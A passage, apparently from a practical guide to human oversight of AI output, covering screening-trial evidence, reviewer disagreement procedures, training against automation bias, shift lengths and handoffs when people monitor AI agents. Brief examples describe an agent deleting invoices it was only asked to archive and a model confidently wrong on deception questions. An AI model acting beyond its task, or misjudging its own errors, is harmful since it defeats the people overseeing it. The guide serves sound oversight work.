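| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

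The trial met its main aim of showing that interval cancers wouldn't rise by more than 20% with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but the difference could be due to chance. The reduction in work is clearer, as radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

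The higher share of cancers caught also needs careful interpretation. The percentages and the interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred with AI. So most of the extra cancers wouldn't have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed, and two years is too short to tell.

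The MASAI trial supports the earlier suggestion of checking only the riskiest outputs twice, but a review team would first have to test its risk score on outputs with known errors. The AI in MASAI scored images of patients, whereas a model that scores its own work may be confident about the very errors that matter, as GPT-5-mini was on the deception questions described earlier. The trial also combined the scores with the marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed.

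AI can also take part without replacing a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's results. An image with a high enough AI score then went to their consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. The AI could add cases for people to discuss but couldn't remove any, which is much safer than letting it break ties.

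### Why reviewers stop disagreeing

Every rule that relies on disagreement fails if reviewers stop expressing it, and rank is one reason they might. Contradicting a manager can affect a junior reviewer's pay or prospects, while letting an error pass usually has no traceable consequence. In the Mayfield case, the head of the unit had endorsed the fingerprint match before the Spanish police objected, so an examiner with doubts would have had to contradict their boss as well as a colleague.

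Time pressure also discourages dissent, because one flag starts a discussion in a case that two acceptances would have closed. The groups judging defendants couldn't move on until everyone chose the same answer, so one holdout kept the others waiting. Measuring reviewers by outputs completed per hour creates much the same pressure.

Being overruled repeatedly may be the most damaging, because it happens even to good reviewers. In the worked case, each reviewer flags about 56 outputs a day that a colleague accepted, and only 10.5 of those are wrong. A competent reviewer is therefore mistaken in about four out of five of these flags. In Norway, only 2% of disputed cases led to a cancer diagnosis after recall, yet disputed cases accounted for nearly a quarter of the cancers that screening found. Reviewers who take each overruling as proof of bad judgement will start to keep doubtful flags to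 themselves, and the team will miss some of the errors that only one person notices.

Managers can warn reviewers to expect this, and should avoid rating them on the share of their flags that others uphold. A better measure is the number of errors each reviewer catches that others missed, as long as someone also tracks false alarms.

Appointing a devil's advocate is of limited use. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people found role-played dissent less persuasive than real dissent, and those playing the role worried about whether the group would accept them. Having each reviewer commit to a verdict before the discussion brings out real disagreements without assigning anyone to dissent.

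### A procedure for disagreements

The blinded check described earlier sends disagreements straight to a third person. Some teams will want the two reviewers to talk first, because many disagreements arise when one reviewer overlooks a fact that the other can point out. But discussion takes more staff time. If two reviewers spent five minutes discussing each of the 111 disputed outputs, they would use 18.5 hours a day between them, compared with 11 hours for a third person spending six minutes on each. A team with that many disagreements could reserve discussion for its most important outputs and send the rest straight to the third person.

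1. Before any discussion, each reviewer records a verdict and a reason, as in the blinded check, and notes how sure they are.
2. If the verdicts differ, the output waits. The same applies if both reviewers flagged it but for different errors, since each error then has only one person behind it.
3. The reviewer who raised the flag speaks first and points to the evidence. The other asks questions before defending the output. A manager who attends speaks last.
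4. The discussion lasts five minutes at most. Reviewers may change their verdicts if they see a fact or an argument that they had missed, and they write down what it was. The other person's seniority, the AI's confidence and the deadline are not acceptable reasons.
5. If they still disagree, the output goes to a third person who wasn't in the discussion and doesn't report to either reviewer. This person examines it and records a verdict before reading the two reasons, then makes the decision.
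6. If the third person can't decide, the output stays on hold until someone gets more information. Nobody uses the AI's own verdict to break the tie.
7. The team keeps the first verdicts beside the final one. Once a month, someone who took no part looks again at a sample of the flags that reviewers withdrew or the third person dismissed.

Suppose one reviewer accepts an AI-written contract and the other flags its 30-day notice period, believing it should be 90 days. They open the client's instructions together. If these clearly specify 90 days, the first reviewer changes the verdict and notes the line that settled it, and the contract goes back for correction within a minute or two. If the instructions specify only "the usual notice", neither reviewer can show the other to be wrong, and the outcome of more discussion would mainly depend on who gives in first. The contract therefore goes to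 the third person, who can telephone the client.

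## Training reviewers to find AI errors

A rule for settling disagreements is useful only if somebody has noticed the error. Suppose an AI-written summary of a lease gives the wrong date for a rent review, and the reviewer accepts it. She may not know how rent reviews work, or she may not know that this model often mixes up dates in long documents. She may never have opened the lease. Or she may have noticed that the date was wrong and said nothing because a senior colleague had already approved the summary.

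Training can aim to improve reviewers' knowledge of the subject, their knowledge of how the AI fails, their habit of checking sources, or their willingness to speak up. Improving one does little for the others.

### Knowing the subject

The obvious way to teach reviewers a subject is to have them judge cases with known answers and explain the answer after each one. Everyday review is a poor substitute because reviewers seldom learn which of their verdicts were wrong. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models how people learn while checking claims with an AI assistant, but it covers only practice in which every claim is followed by a correct explanation naming the rule that decides it. Earlier research it cites suggests that mixing several rules in practice helps people learn which one applies. For example, a trainee could practise on notice periods, liability caps and payment terms in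 random order instead of finishing one topic before starting the next.

The theory predicts that people who can still judge claims accurately some time after training will reject more of an assistant's wrong verdicts, without rejecting more of its right ones. This assumes that they keep checking, and it covers only the rules they practised. The model doesn't address whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar errors. Still, the prediction is a good reason to test trainees without the AI and some days after the lesson, since someone who judges well only with the assistant's help is poorly equipped to notice its mistakes.

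Reviewers may be experts in only part of the work their job title covers. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI when they work just outside their own field, for example when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Practice cases should therefore come from the work that each person will review.

### Practising with an AI that fails

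Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. According to *Verification Learning Theory*, such a notice probably has little effect, and even less once users have seen the assistant be right. As an alternative, researchers in Berlin tested letting the automated system fail during practice.

In an early experiment, some trainees received wrong diagnoses from an automated aid, while others only heard that the aid could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but looked at the instruments no more often than the second group when the aid was reporting no problem. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) describe this result in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, and then test the effect of practice with an alarm that doesn't sound when it should.

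In one experiment, 23 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In an hour of practice with ten faults, the aid detected all ten for one group but missed two for the other. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done. They then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred.

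When the aid first missed a fault in this working period, 80% of the students who had only been warned also overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. At the next missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first one. A review team can learn the same way, but the people who relied on the output bear the consequences of the missed error.

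The practice reduced only omission errors. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. None of them had seen a wrong diagnosis during practice.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, show that seeing an automated aid give a wrong diagnosis does reduce commission errors. They used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. After a further 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, 2 (4.5%) followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 (20%) of the other 44.

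Among students who worked the full two hours, those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to check each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Those who had seen the failure didn't take significantly longer, and the difference in checking lasted until the end of the session. Neither experiment tested whether the benefit lasts until the next day.

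Practice should therefore include both types of failure. For an AI that checks contracts, the practice set needs harmless clauses that the AI wrongly reports as illegal and illegal clauses that it overlooks. Reviewers need this practice even if both types have been explained to them, because teaching Skitka's crews about both reduced only their commission errors.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. The Berlin results are consistent with this, because some students still made errors after seeing the aid fail. But for real reviewers, even half of the fall from 20% to 4.5% would be well worth a few hours of practice.

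### Courses on judging AI output

Studies of courses about language models are less encouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, held in Pakistan in summer 2025, of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to the trial's registration, Akhtar et al. (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

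Each doctor then worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The course didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but it may have helped. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much worse they would have done. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores, so part of the gap may reflect a lack of correct advice rather than harm from the mistakes.

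Shorter lessons can change what people know and do, at least briefly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task. The researchers don't expect so short a workshop to produce stable expertise, and recommend measuring pupils' behaviour as well as their self-reports. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which five three-minute videos improved people's knowledge of AI and their confidence in using it. Neither knowledge nor confidence is the same as catching errors, and a reviewer who gains confidence but not accuracy may be worse than before.

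Teaching reviewers the weaknesses of one particular model might work better. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines this idea after an earlier teaching method had failed with language models. The effect varied between subjects, perhaps because some descriptions of a model's failures are harder to apply to a new question. For example, telling reviewers that a model miscounts deadlines that run past the end of a month gives them a clearer idea of what to check than telling them it is weak on law.

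The paper also proposes testing such teaching by whether the person can predict where the AI will be wrong, rather than by how accurate the person and the AI are together. A reviewer may rightly suspect an answer but not know enough to correct it. In that case, the lesson on failures has worked, and the reviewer needs more training in the subject.

### Checking the source

Some errors need hardly any expertise to catch. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six invented citations. The lawyers could have caught the error without knowing more law, by looking up the cases.

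Some evidence suggests that looking at sources helps. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a model's wrong answers and more on its right ones when the answers came with sources. The experiment changed the display but didn't train people, so it doesn't show that training can teach them to look at sources. Telling people to check is unlikely to be enough, as it made no significant difference to Skitka's crews.

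Reviewers can also miss an error after opening the source that reveals it. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the last wrong diagnosis, and 5 of them had looked at all the readings needed to recognise that it was wrong. Most of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. The researchers found this out by stopping the simulation after the verdict and asking the student which readings they had looked at and how those readings related to one another.

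A trainer can use the same questions as an exercise. After a trainee accepts a summary of a lease, the trainer closes both documents and asks what the lease says about the rent review. Trainees who can't answer learn that they looked at the lease without properly checking the summary against it, which a record of opened files wouldn't show.

### Speaking up

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned the fuel but did not convey how urgent the situation was. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Accidents like this led airlines to introduce crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, divide work and cross-check one another.

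Flight crews discuss past accidents, fly difficult situations in a simulator and then review their own behaviour with an instructor. Many learn a set way to raise a concern, which is to state the fact, say why it matters and propose what to do. Someone watching an AI agent could say: "The agent is deleting the March invoices. The task was to archive them. Stop it now." This is harder to dismiss than "Are you sure about those invoices?"

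Crews generally like crew resource management courses, express more favourable attitudes to teamwork afterwards, and communicate and cross-check better in simulators. The evidence that the training prevents accidents is much weaker, largely because accidents are so rare. An airline that makes 400,000 flights a year and has one serious accident in every two million flights would expect one accident every five years. If the training halved the risk, the airline would expect one every ten years, and would need decades of records to tell the improvement from luck. Aircraft and air traffic control would also have improved in that time.

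AI review teams make mistakes far more often than airlines have accidents, so they could find out much sooner whether training people to speak up reduces the number of errors that get past review. The training would probably help only with errors that somebody has noticed. For example, a reviewer who hasn't read the lease won't know that the AI got a date wrong, however willing they are to speak up.

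### When the model changes

When a company replaces its AI model, reviewers' knowledge of the subject stays useful, but what they learned about the old model's failures can mislead them. Suppose a model invents court cases, and reviewers learn to check that each case exists. The next version cites only real cases, some of which don't support the argument. Reviewers who still check only that the cases exist will approve the document.

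People may also be slow to revise their opinion of a system. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people's trust in an automated aid depended on how reliable it was at first and didn't follow later changes in reliability, even though they had immediate feedback on their own performance. Reviewers who first used a model when it was good at dates might keep trusting its dates after an update makes them less accurate.

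Before a new version goes into use, the team can run it on old cases with known answers and collect its mistakes. These become the new practice set. A team should repeat the practice on failures when:

- the supplier changes the model, even if its name stays the same;
- someone changes the model's instructions, its tools or the documents it can read;
- the team starts to review a new kind of work;
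- an escape comes to light that resembles nothing in the practice set;
- a reviewer misses known errors placed among real outputs, a trigger for retraining that Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

### Losing skill by only reviewing

A person who reviews contracts all day gets no practice drafting them. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this general problem an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and become less able to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" when they apply this idea to people who supervise AI agents.

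Their evidence is suggestive but uneven. They cite early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between regions of the brain. People who delegate their writing presumably think less about it at the time, so the weaker connectivity doesn't establish that they write worse afterwards. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a laboratory result that fits the argument more directly. People had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid in the experiment.

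Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. People may adapt, but reviewers are a special case because their job is to catch language models when they fail. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic but have done little harm, because they are highly reliable. Language models are not yet reliable in the same way.

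As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They don't say how often, and they don't test the proposal in their paper. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of a reviewer's time. The reviewer could draft a contract from scratch and then compare it with the AI's draft for the same client, which may also reveal what the AI tends to leave out. New staff need more of this practice than experienced staff, because people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill.

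Feedback may help people notice how much they delegate to AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who solved problems with an AI assistant received short summaries of what they had asked it to do and which parts of the method they had worked through themselves. The summaries reduced how much of the thinking they left to the assistant. Similar feedback might help reviewers who use an AI checker, though doing more of the thinking themselves doesn't guarantee they would find more errors.

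### A training sequence for a new pair

The sequence below trains two people to review AI-written contracts. Its order follows a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which students practised for about four hours without the aid and had to pass a test before using it. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on people who review AI output.

1. **Solo practice with known answers.** Each person judges contracts without any help from AI, with different types of error in random order. An explanation follows every verdict. After a few days, each takes a short test, also without AI, and repeats the weak topics.
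2. **Practice on failures.** Each person reviews real outputs of the current model, together with an AI checker's findings. Some findings are wrong, and some errors have no finding at all. The trainer gives each person their own results after every batch, and sometimes asks what the source said.
3. **Paired practice in assigned roles.** One person directs an agent while the other monitors its log, and then they swap. The trainer arranges for the agent to do something wrong and sometimes asks the person directing it to defend the mistake, so that the monitor has to insist. They also practise blinded checks and discussing a disagreement.
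4. **A qualifying test.** Each person works alone on outputs that contain errors they have not seen in practice, including some of unfamiliar types. The team sets the pass mark beforehand, with a limit on false alarms, since anyone can catch every error by flagging everything.

The test needs enough errors to separate good reviewers from lucky ones. With 10 errors and a pass mark of 6, a reviewer who catches only half of all errors has a 38% chance of passing. With 40 errors and a pass mark of 25, that chance falls to about 8%. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would fail the longer test about 12% of the time, so those who fail should have a second attempt with new material.

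At the worked case's error rate of 5%, a test with 40 errors would need 800 outputs and take 40 hours. Raising the error rate to 20% reduces this to 200 outputs and 10 hours. But errors are rarer at work, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them there than in the test.

If both reviewers take the same test, the trainer can also see whether they make a good pair. Two reviewers who each miss 12 of the 40 errors would share three or four misses if their misses were independent. If they share eight, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5, and each would probably do better with a different partner.

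## Shifts, rotation and handoffs

A team has to decide how long each person reviews at a stretch, how long two reviewers stay partners, and how one person passes unfinished work to the next. Shorter stints keep people fresh but create more handoffs, and at each handoff the next reviewer may fail to learn something the last one knew.

### How long people can keep watch

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. Researchers later had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. The observers also did worse after half an hour, and the researchers recommended 30-minute shifts for work that needs constant attention. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Some attribute it to mental overload and others to having too little to do.

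*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules that grew out of research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance as a task goes on. Airport staff who examine X-ray images of bags take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and people who screen cervical samples take one every 10 to 15. But most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed target harms nobody. A medical database listed 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, and the researchers knew of only four that had measured it in real work. In one of those, some airport screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while others worked for up to an hour and could take a break whenever they wanted. The two groups caught similar shares of the simulated threats.

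### A test on a million mammograms

If the two experts who read each mammogram work through a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, they are likely to miss the same cancers. An English trial with more than a million women tested having the two experts work through each batch in opposite orders. The researchers expected the readers to disagree more often and so to find more cancers, according to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. The change had no effect in short working sessions.

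This result is weak evidence that readers don't tire, because reversing the order would help little even if they did. Suppose each reviewer in the worked case catches 80% of errors at the start of a batch, falling steadily to 60% at the end. Two reviewers together catch 90.7% of errors if they work in the same order and 91.3% if they work in opposite orders, a difference of about one error every three days. Screening found roughly 8,800 cancers in the trial, and an improvement of that size would have added about 30, too few to distinguish from chance.

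Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a better test on the same data by following each of 360 experts through their working sessions. The table shows how the experts' behaviour changed the longer they worked without a break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position since the last break | Women recalled for more tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
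| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts became faster and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers detected no change in the share of cancers the experts caught, but a modest decline is still possible. With every five further women examined, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by an estimated 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If the effect builds up steadily, the interval for the change in odds over 200 women runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 3%.

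The experts probably became more reluctant to recall anyone as a session went on, and a break partly reversed this. Data from Norway's screening programme suggest that such reluctance makes radiologists miss slightly more cancers. Over the first 100 cases of a session, radiologists there recalled about 10 fewer healthy women per 1,000 but also found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000, or one fewer cancer for every 50 false alarms avoided.

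Whether this counts as a vigilance decrement depends on the definition. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, use the term for either a fall in the share of real problems that people catch or a rise in the share of normal cases that they correctly clear. The English experts fit this definition because they correctly cleared a larger share of normal cases, which is welcome if they miss no more cancers.

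### Choosing the length of a stint

The English experts set their own pace and stopped when they liked, so their results support letting people choose their breaks. They don't show that anyone can safely work for two hours when required to. Experts can also take in a lot from their first glance at a mammogram, but a reviewer who gets through contracts 25% faster by the end of the morning may be reading less of each one.

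Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is a reason not to assume that AI review works like breast screening, although fatigue may explain only part of the decline. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' working hours, describes the evidence on how long to work without a break as apparently contradictory, possibly because the jobs studied differ so much.

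For AI review, the most important difference is probably who sets the pace. People reviewing documents set their own, as the experts reading mammograms did. A team can let reviewers choose their own breaks and record how many outputs each person has reviewed since the last one. If reviewers flag fewer outputs as a session goes on, the team should check whether they are raising fewer false alarms or missing more errors. When two people review the same batch, the team can also have them work through it in opposite orders, which adds no work.

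Someone watching an AI agent live is more like the observer of the clock hand, because a problem can appear at any moment. Shorter stints make more sense here, and so does pausing the agent during the monitor's breaks, which avoids handing the work to someone who knows less about it.

### Keeping or changing partners

Two reviewers who have worked together for months waste little time because each knows what the other usually checks and what they mean by "probably fine". They also remember the reasons for old decisions, such as accepting an unusual clause for one client. A new partner has to learn all this, but may also question whether accepting the clause was a good idea.

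Airlines routinely pair pilots who have never met, and rely on standard procedures so that each knows what to expect from the other. American law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step down after five years, so that someone new examines the accounts. These practices are useful precedents, but they don't establish which arrangement catches more errors.

The inspection experiments described earlier suggest that people in long partnerships may check less after seeing many correct verdicts from their partner. Blinded checks remove much of this risk without splitting up the pair, so rotation matters most where partners have to see each other's work, such as when one person directs an agent and the other monitors it.

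Partners who discuss every disagreement may come to share standards. They will then disagree less and may more often miss the same problems, even though each is as accurate as before.

Pairs of reviewers are difficult to compare. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study, could not compare all pairs of radiologists because some had read too few mammograms together. A review team will soon have the same problem. To distinguish reliably between a pair that catches 91% of errors and one that catches 82.6%, the team needs about 250 known errors for each pair, and ten reviewers can form 45 pairs.

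A sensible compromise is to keep partners together while the work depends on what they remember, such as during one long agent task, and to change them between tasks. Reviewers of unrelated documents lose little context by changing partners, so they could rotate every week. Six reviewers working in pairs can then cover every possible pairing in five weeks. If two people supervise the same system for months, the team should replace only one of them at a time.

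### What gets lost in a handoff

A handoff transfers responsibility for unfinished supervision from one reviewer to another. When an AI agent is partway through a task, the next reviewer can read its log to see what it has done, but the log doesn't include checks that nobody has done yet. If the previous reviewer found one result odd and meant to look at it again, the next reviewer won't learn this from the log. The log may show that the agent has permission to delete files, but not that the previous reviewer planned to withdraw this permission within the hour.

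Suppose an open concern has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff. A ten-hour task with two-hour stints has four handoffs, so the concern has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of reaching the last reviewer. If there are three such concerns and their survival is independent, the chance that all three reach the last reviewer is 28%.

| Length of each stint | Handoffs in ten hours | Chance that a concern survives them all |
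|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 | 90% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 66% |
| 1 hour | 9 | 39% |
| 20 minutes | 29 | 5% |

Airport screeners can work in twenty-minute stints because they can judge each bag on its own. The same limit would be a poor choice for supervising a long agent task.

Better handoffs help a great deal. If a concern has a 98% chance of surviving each handoff, it has a 92% chance of surviving four. The team can also keep a running list of concerns that nobody rewrites, so that a concern doesn't have to be passed from person to person. If each later reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing a concern that the first reviewer listed, the fifth reviewer has that chance even if the three in between all overlooked it.

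### Errors soon after a handoff

Air traffic controllers hand over responsibility for aircraft in flight, and American researchers have studied their errors for decades. An operational error occurs when a controller's action or inaction lets aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) cites an analysis in which about 15% to 18% of all errors occurred in each of the first three ten-minute periods after a change of controller. The first ten minutes consistently had the highest share, despite repeated efforts to improve the briefing between controllers.

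These percentages don't prove that handoffs cause errors, because every stint includes a first ten minutes but few last more than 80. Suppose a third of stints last 30 minutes, a third last 60 and a third last 90, and controllers are equally likely to make an error at any moment. Each of the first three ten-minute periods would then contain 16.7% of the errors, which is in the middle of the reported range.

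*Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) proposes a measure that accounts for how long air traffic controllers work, and evaluates it on 1,397,206 records of time on duty. A review team can also correct for time worked if its software records when each person starts and stops.

There are still good reasons to expect some extra risk from a handover. A new controller may take over at a busy time, get a poor briefing, or need several minutes to understand the traffic. *The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)*, a guide to controllers' handovers, adds that the two controllers may overlap too briefly, that either may be in a hurry, and that greetings and chat can interrupt the briefing.

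Bailey and colleagues also describe a subtler failure, based on a European model of how a controller takes over. Ideally, the new controller works out the previous one's plan, imagines what will happen if it continues, and looks for conflicts before adopting or changing it. But a controller who knows the airspace well may skip these steps and rely on a general feel for the traffic, and can then miss something the old plan depended on, such as an aircraft that has to turn within the next ten minutes.

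An experienced reviewer can make the same mistake with an AI agent. She may have supervised 20 similar tasks and assume this one works the same way, even though her colleague has let the agent skip its usual backup and intends to make one by hand. A complete briefing makes this less likely, but she also has to think through what the agent will do next.

### How air traffic controllers hand over

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out a standard procedure in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014). It has four stages.

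1. **Preview.** The new controller reads the displayed information, watches the traffic and listens to the radio, then indicates that the briefing may begin.
2. **Briefing.** The outgoing controller explains anything unusual, the traffic and the state of communication with each aircraft. The new controller asks questions until everything is clear.
3. **Transfer.** The new controller states that he or she has taken responsibility, and the outgoing controller releases the position and notes the time.
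4. **Review.** The outgoing controller stays to compare the checklist and notes with the situation, reports anything left out, and sees whether the new controller needs help.

The new controller studies the displays before the briefing starts, so the two controllers can spend the briefing on what the displays don't show. Both are equally responsible for making the briefing complete, so neither can blame the other for failing to ask about something or mention it. Under the procedure, controllers should also write down important information as it arises instead of trying to remember it at the end of a stint.

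The FAA changed the procedure in 2011 after several losses of communication with aircraft (FAA, *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet*, 2011). More recently, it told controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing (FAA, *Explanation of Changes*). These revisions suggest that even professionals who hand over every day forget items they know well.

Office teams are more likely to skip the final review than any other stage, because the outgoing reviewer wants to go home. The review takes only perhaps ten minutes of one person's time, and the team can make room for it by overlapping the two shifts. The team should also avoid replacing the person directing an agent and the person monitoring it at the same time, since the FAA asks for extra care when several controllers change at once.

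### The I-PASS study

Hospitals have stronger evidence that better handoffs prevent errors. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a study of doctors in training at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The doctors learned a method called I-PASS, whose letters stand for the parts of a handoff:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
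- **Patient summary:** what has happened and what the plan is.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do then.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points back.

The doctors attended a two-hour workshop and did an hour of role play. Senior doctors then watched real handoffs and gave feedback. At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months before introducing the method and for six months afterwards, at the same time of year. They reviewed 10,740 admissions.

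| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries that an error caused | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and the injuries they caused by 30%. Injuries that happened without an error barely changed. Better handoffs should not affect those injuries, so it is less likely that the improvement came from having healthier patients in the second period. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

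However, the analysis compared each hospital with its own past, not with hospitals that kept their usual practices, so other improvements may have contributed. The nurses who looked for errors also knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. At one hospital, errors fell unusually far, from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction is about 17%.

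The effect may be narrower than the headline figures, or the way errors were counted may have changed. Medication errors made up about half of all errors at the start and did not fall significantly. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, a surprisingly large drop for a change in how doctors talk to one another. The study tested the method together with its training and publicity, so it can't show whether the five-letter mnemonic alone would have helped.

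The method fits AI supervision well because the next person takes over an unfinished case that may get worse. It fits less well where reviewers take unrelated cases from a shared remote queue, since they finish most cases before anyone else needs to know about them.

### The Nogales drone crash

Control can also pass between machines, and this handoff can fail even if the people have briefed one another. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection drone crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. A contractor's pilots flew the drone from a ground station, taking turns every couple of hours.

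*Brief of Accident* (2007), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes the crash. The station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the drone from one while a border agent worked its camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose middle position cut off fuel to the engine when the console was used to fly the drone, but locked the camera's iris when it was used to work the camera. The lever on the camera console usually stayed in the middle position.

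The pilot took over at 3:00 in the morning after a briefing he called normal. Soon afterwards his console froze, and he moved control to the camera console. The checklist required him to match the levers first, with a pilot in each seat, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. The camera console's lever was in the middle when control passed to it at 3:32:57, and the engine lost its fuel.

An engine warning appeared four seconds later. But the station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height and did not know why. He decided to have the ground transmitter shut down, which should have made the drone climb and follow a preset route, but it could not climb without engine power. The station lost all data from the drone about two minutes after the transfer.

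The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of an instructor who was supposed to be in the station with him. The pilot had flown this model for only 27 hours and had not completed the training modules on handover procedures. The console also had a history of freezing, with 16 such failures in the station's log since the previous December.

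The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) also criticises the design. In 2004, the engine of a very similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard stopped in the same way after a change of operating positions, but the crew restarted it. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles did not match. Such a block is a better safeguard than a checklist, which people are most likely to skip in an emergency.

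The flight also had an outdated setting. The pilot who prepared it had set the automatic route's altitude to 9,000 feet, and nobody raised it when the drone moved to an area that required a higher altitude. The low setting probably made little difference once the engine had stopped. Still, a briefing that covers only changes since the last shift will miss a setting that should have been changed but wasn't.

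When a review team moves an AI agent from one person's screen to another's, the agent may start to receive approvals that nobody intended. Suppose the second reviewer normally supervises a harmless test agent, and her screen approves routine commands automatically. If she takes over an agent that is changing customer records, her screen may approve that agent's commands too. The software should compare the two screens' permissions and limits before a transfer, and block the transfer until they match. If the first screen has failed, so they can't be compared, the agent should stop and wait.

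### A handoff note for a ten-hour task

Suppose the company from the sample role sheet has an AI agent moving customer accounts to a new billing system. The agent started at 8:00, and should move the last of 45 batches by 17:00 and delete the old records by 18:00. Luis Duarte has been monitoring it and is due to hand over to Hanna Weiss at 13:00. A poor note might read:

> It's going well and is a bit over halfway. There are a few odd addresses, but the agent is dealing with them. It has delete permission. It should finish by six. You can ring me if there's a problem.

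Every sentence could be true, yet Hanna can't tell what the agent may delete, whether anybody has checked the addresses, or what would count as a problem. A good note answers those questions:

| Part | Luis's note at 13:00 |
|---|---|
| Risk | Moderate now. High from about 17:00, when the agent will ask to delete the old records. |
| Progress | Batches 1 to 25 of 45 have moved. I paused the agent after batch 25. |
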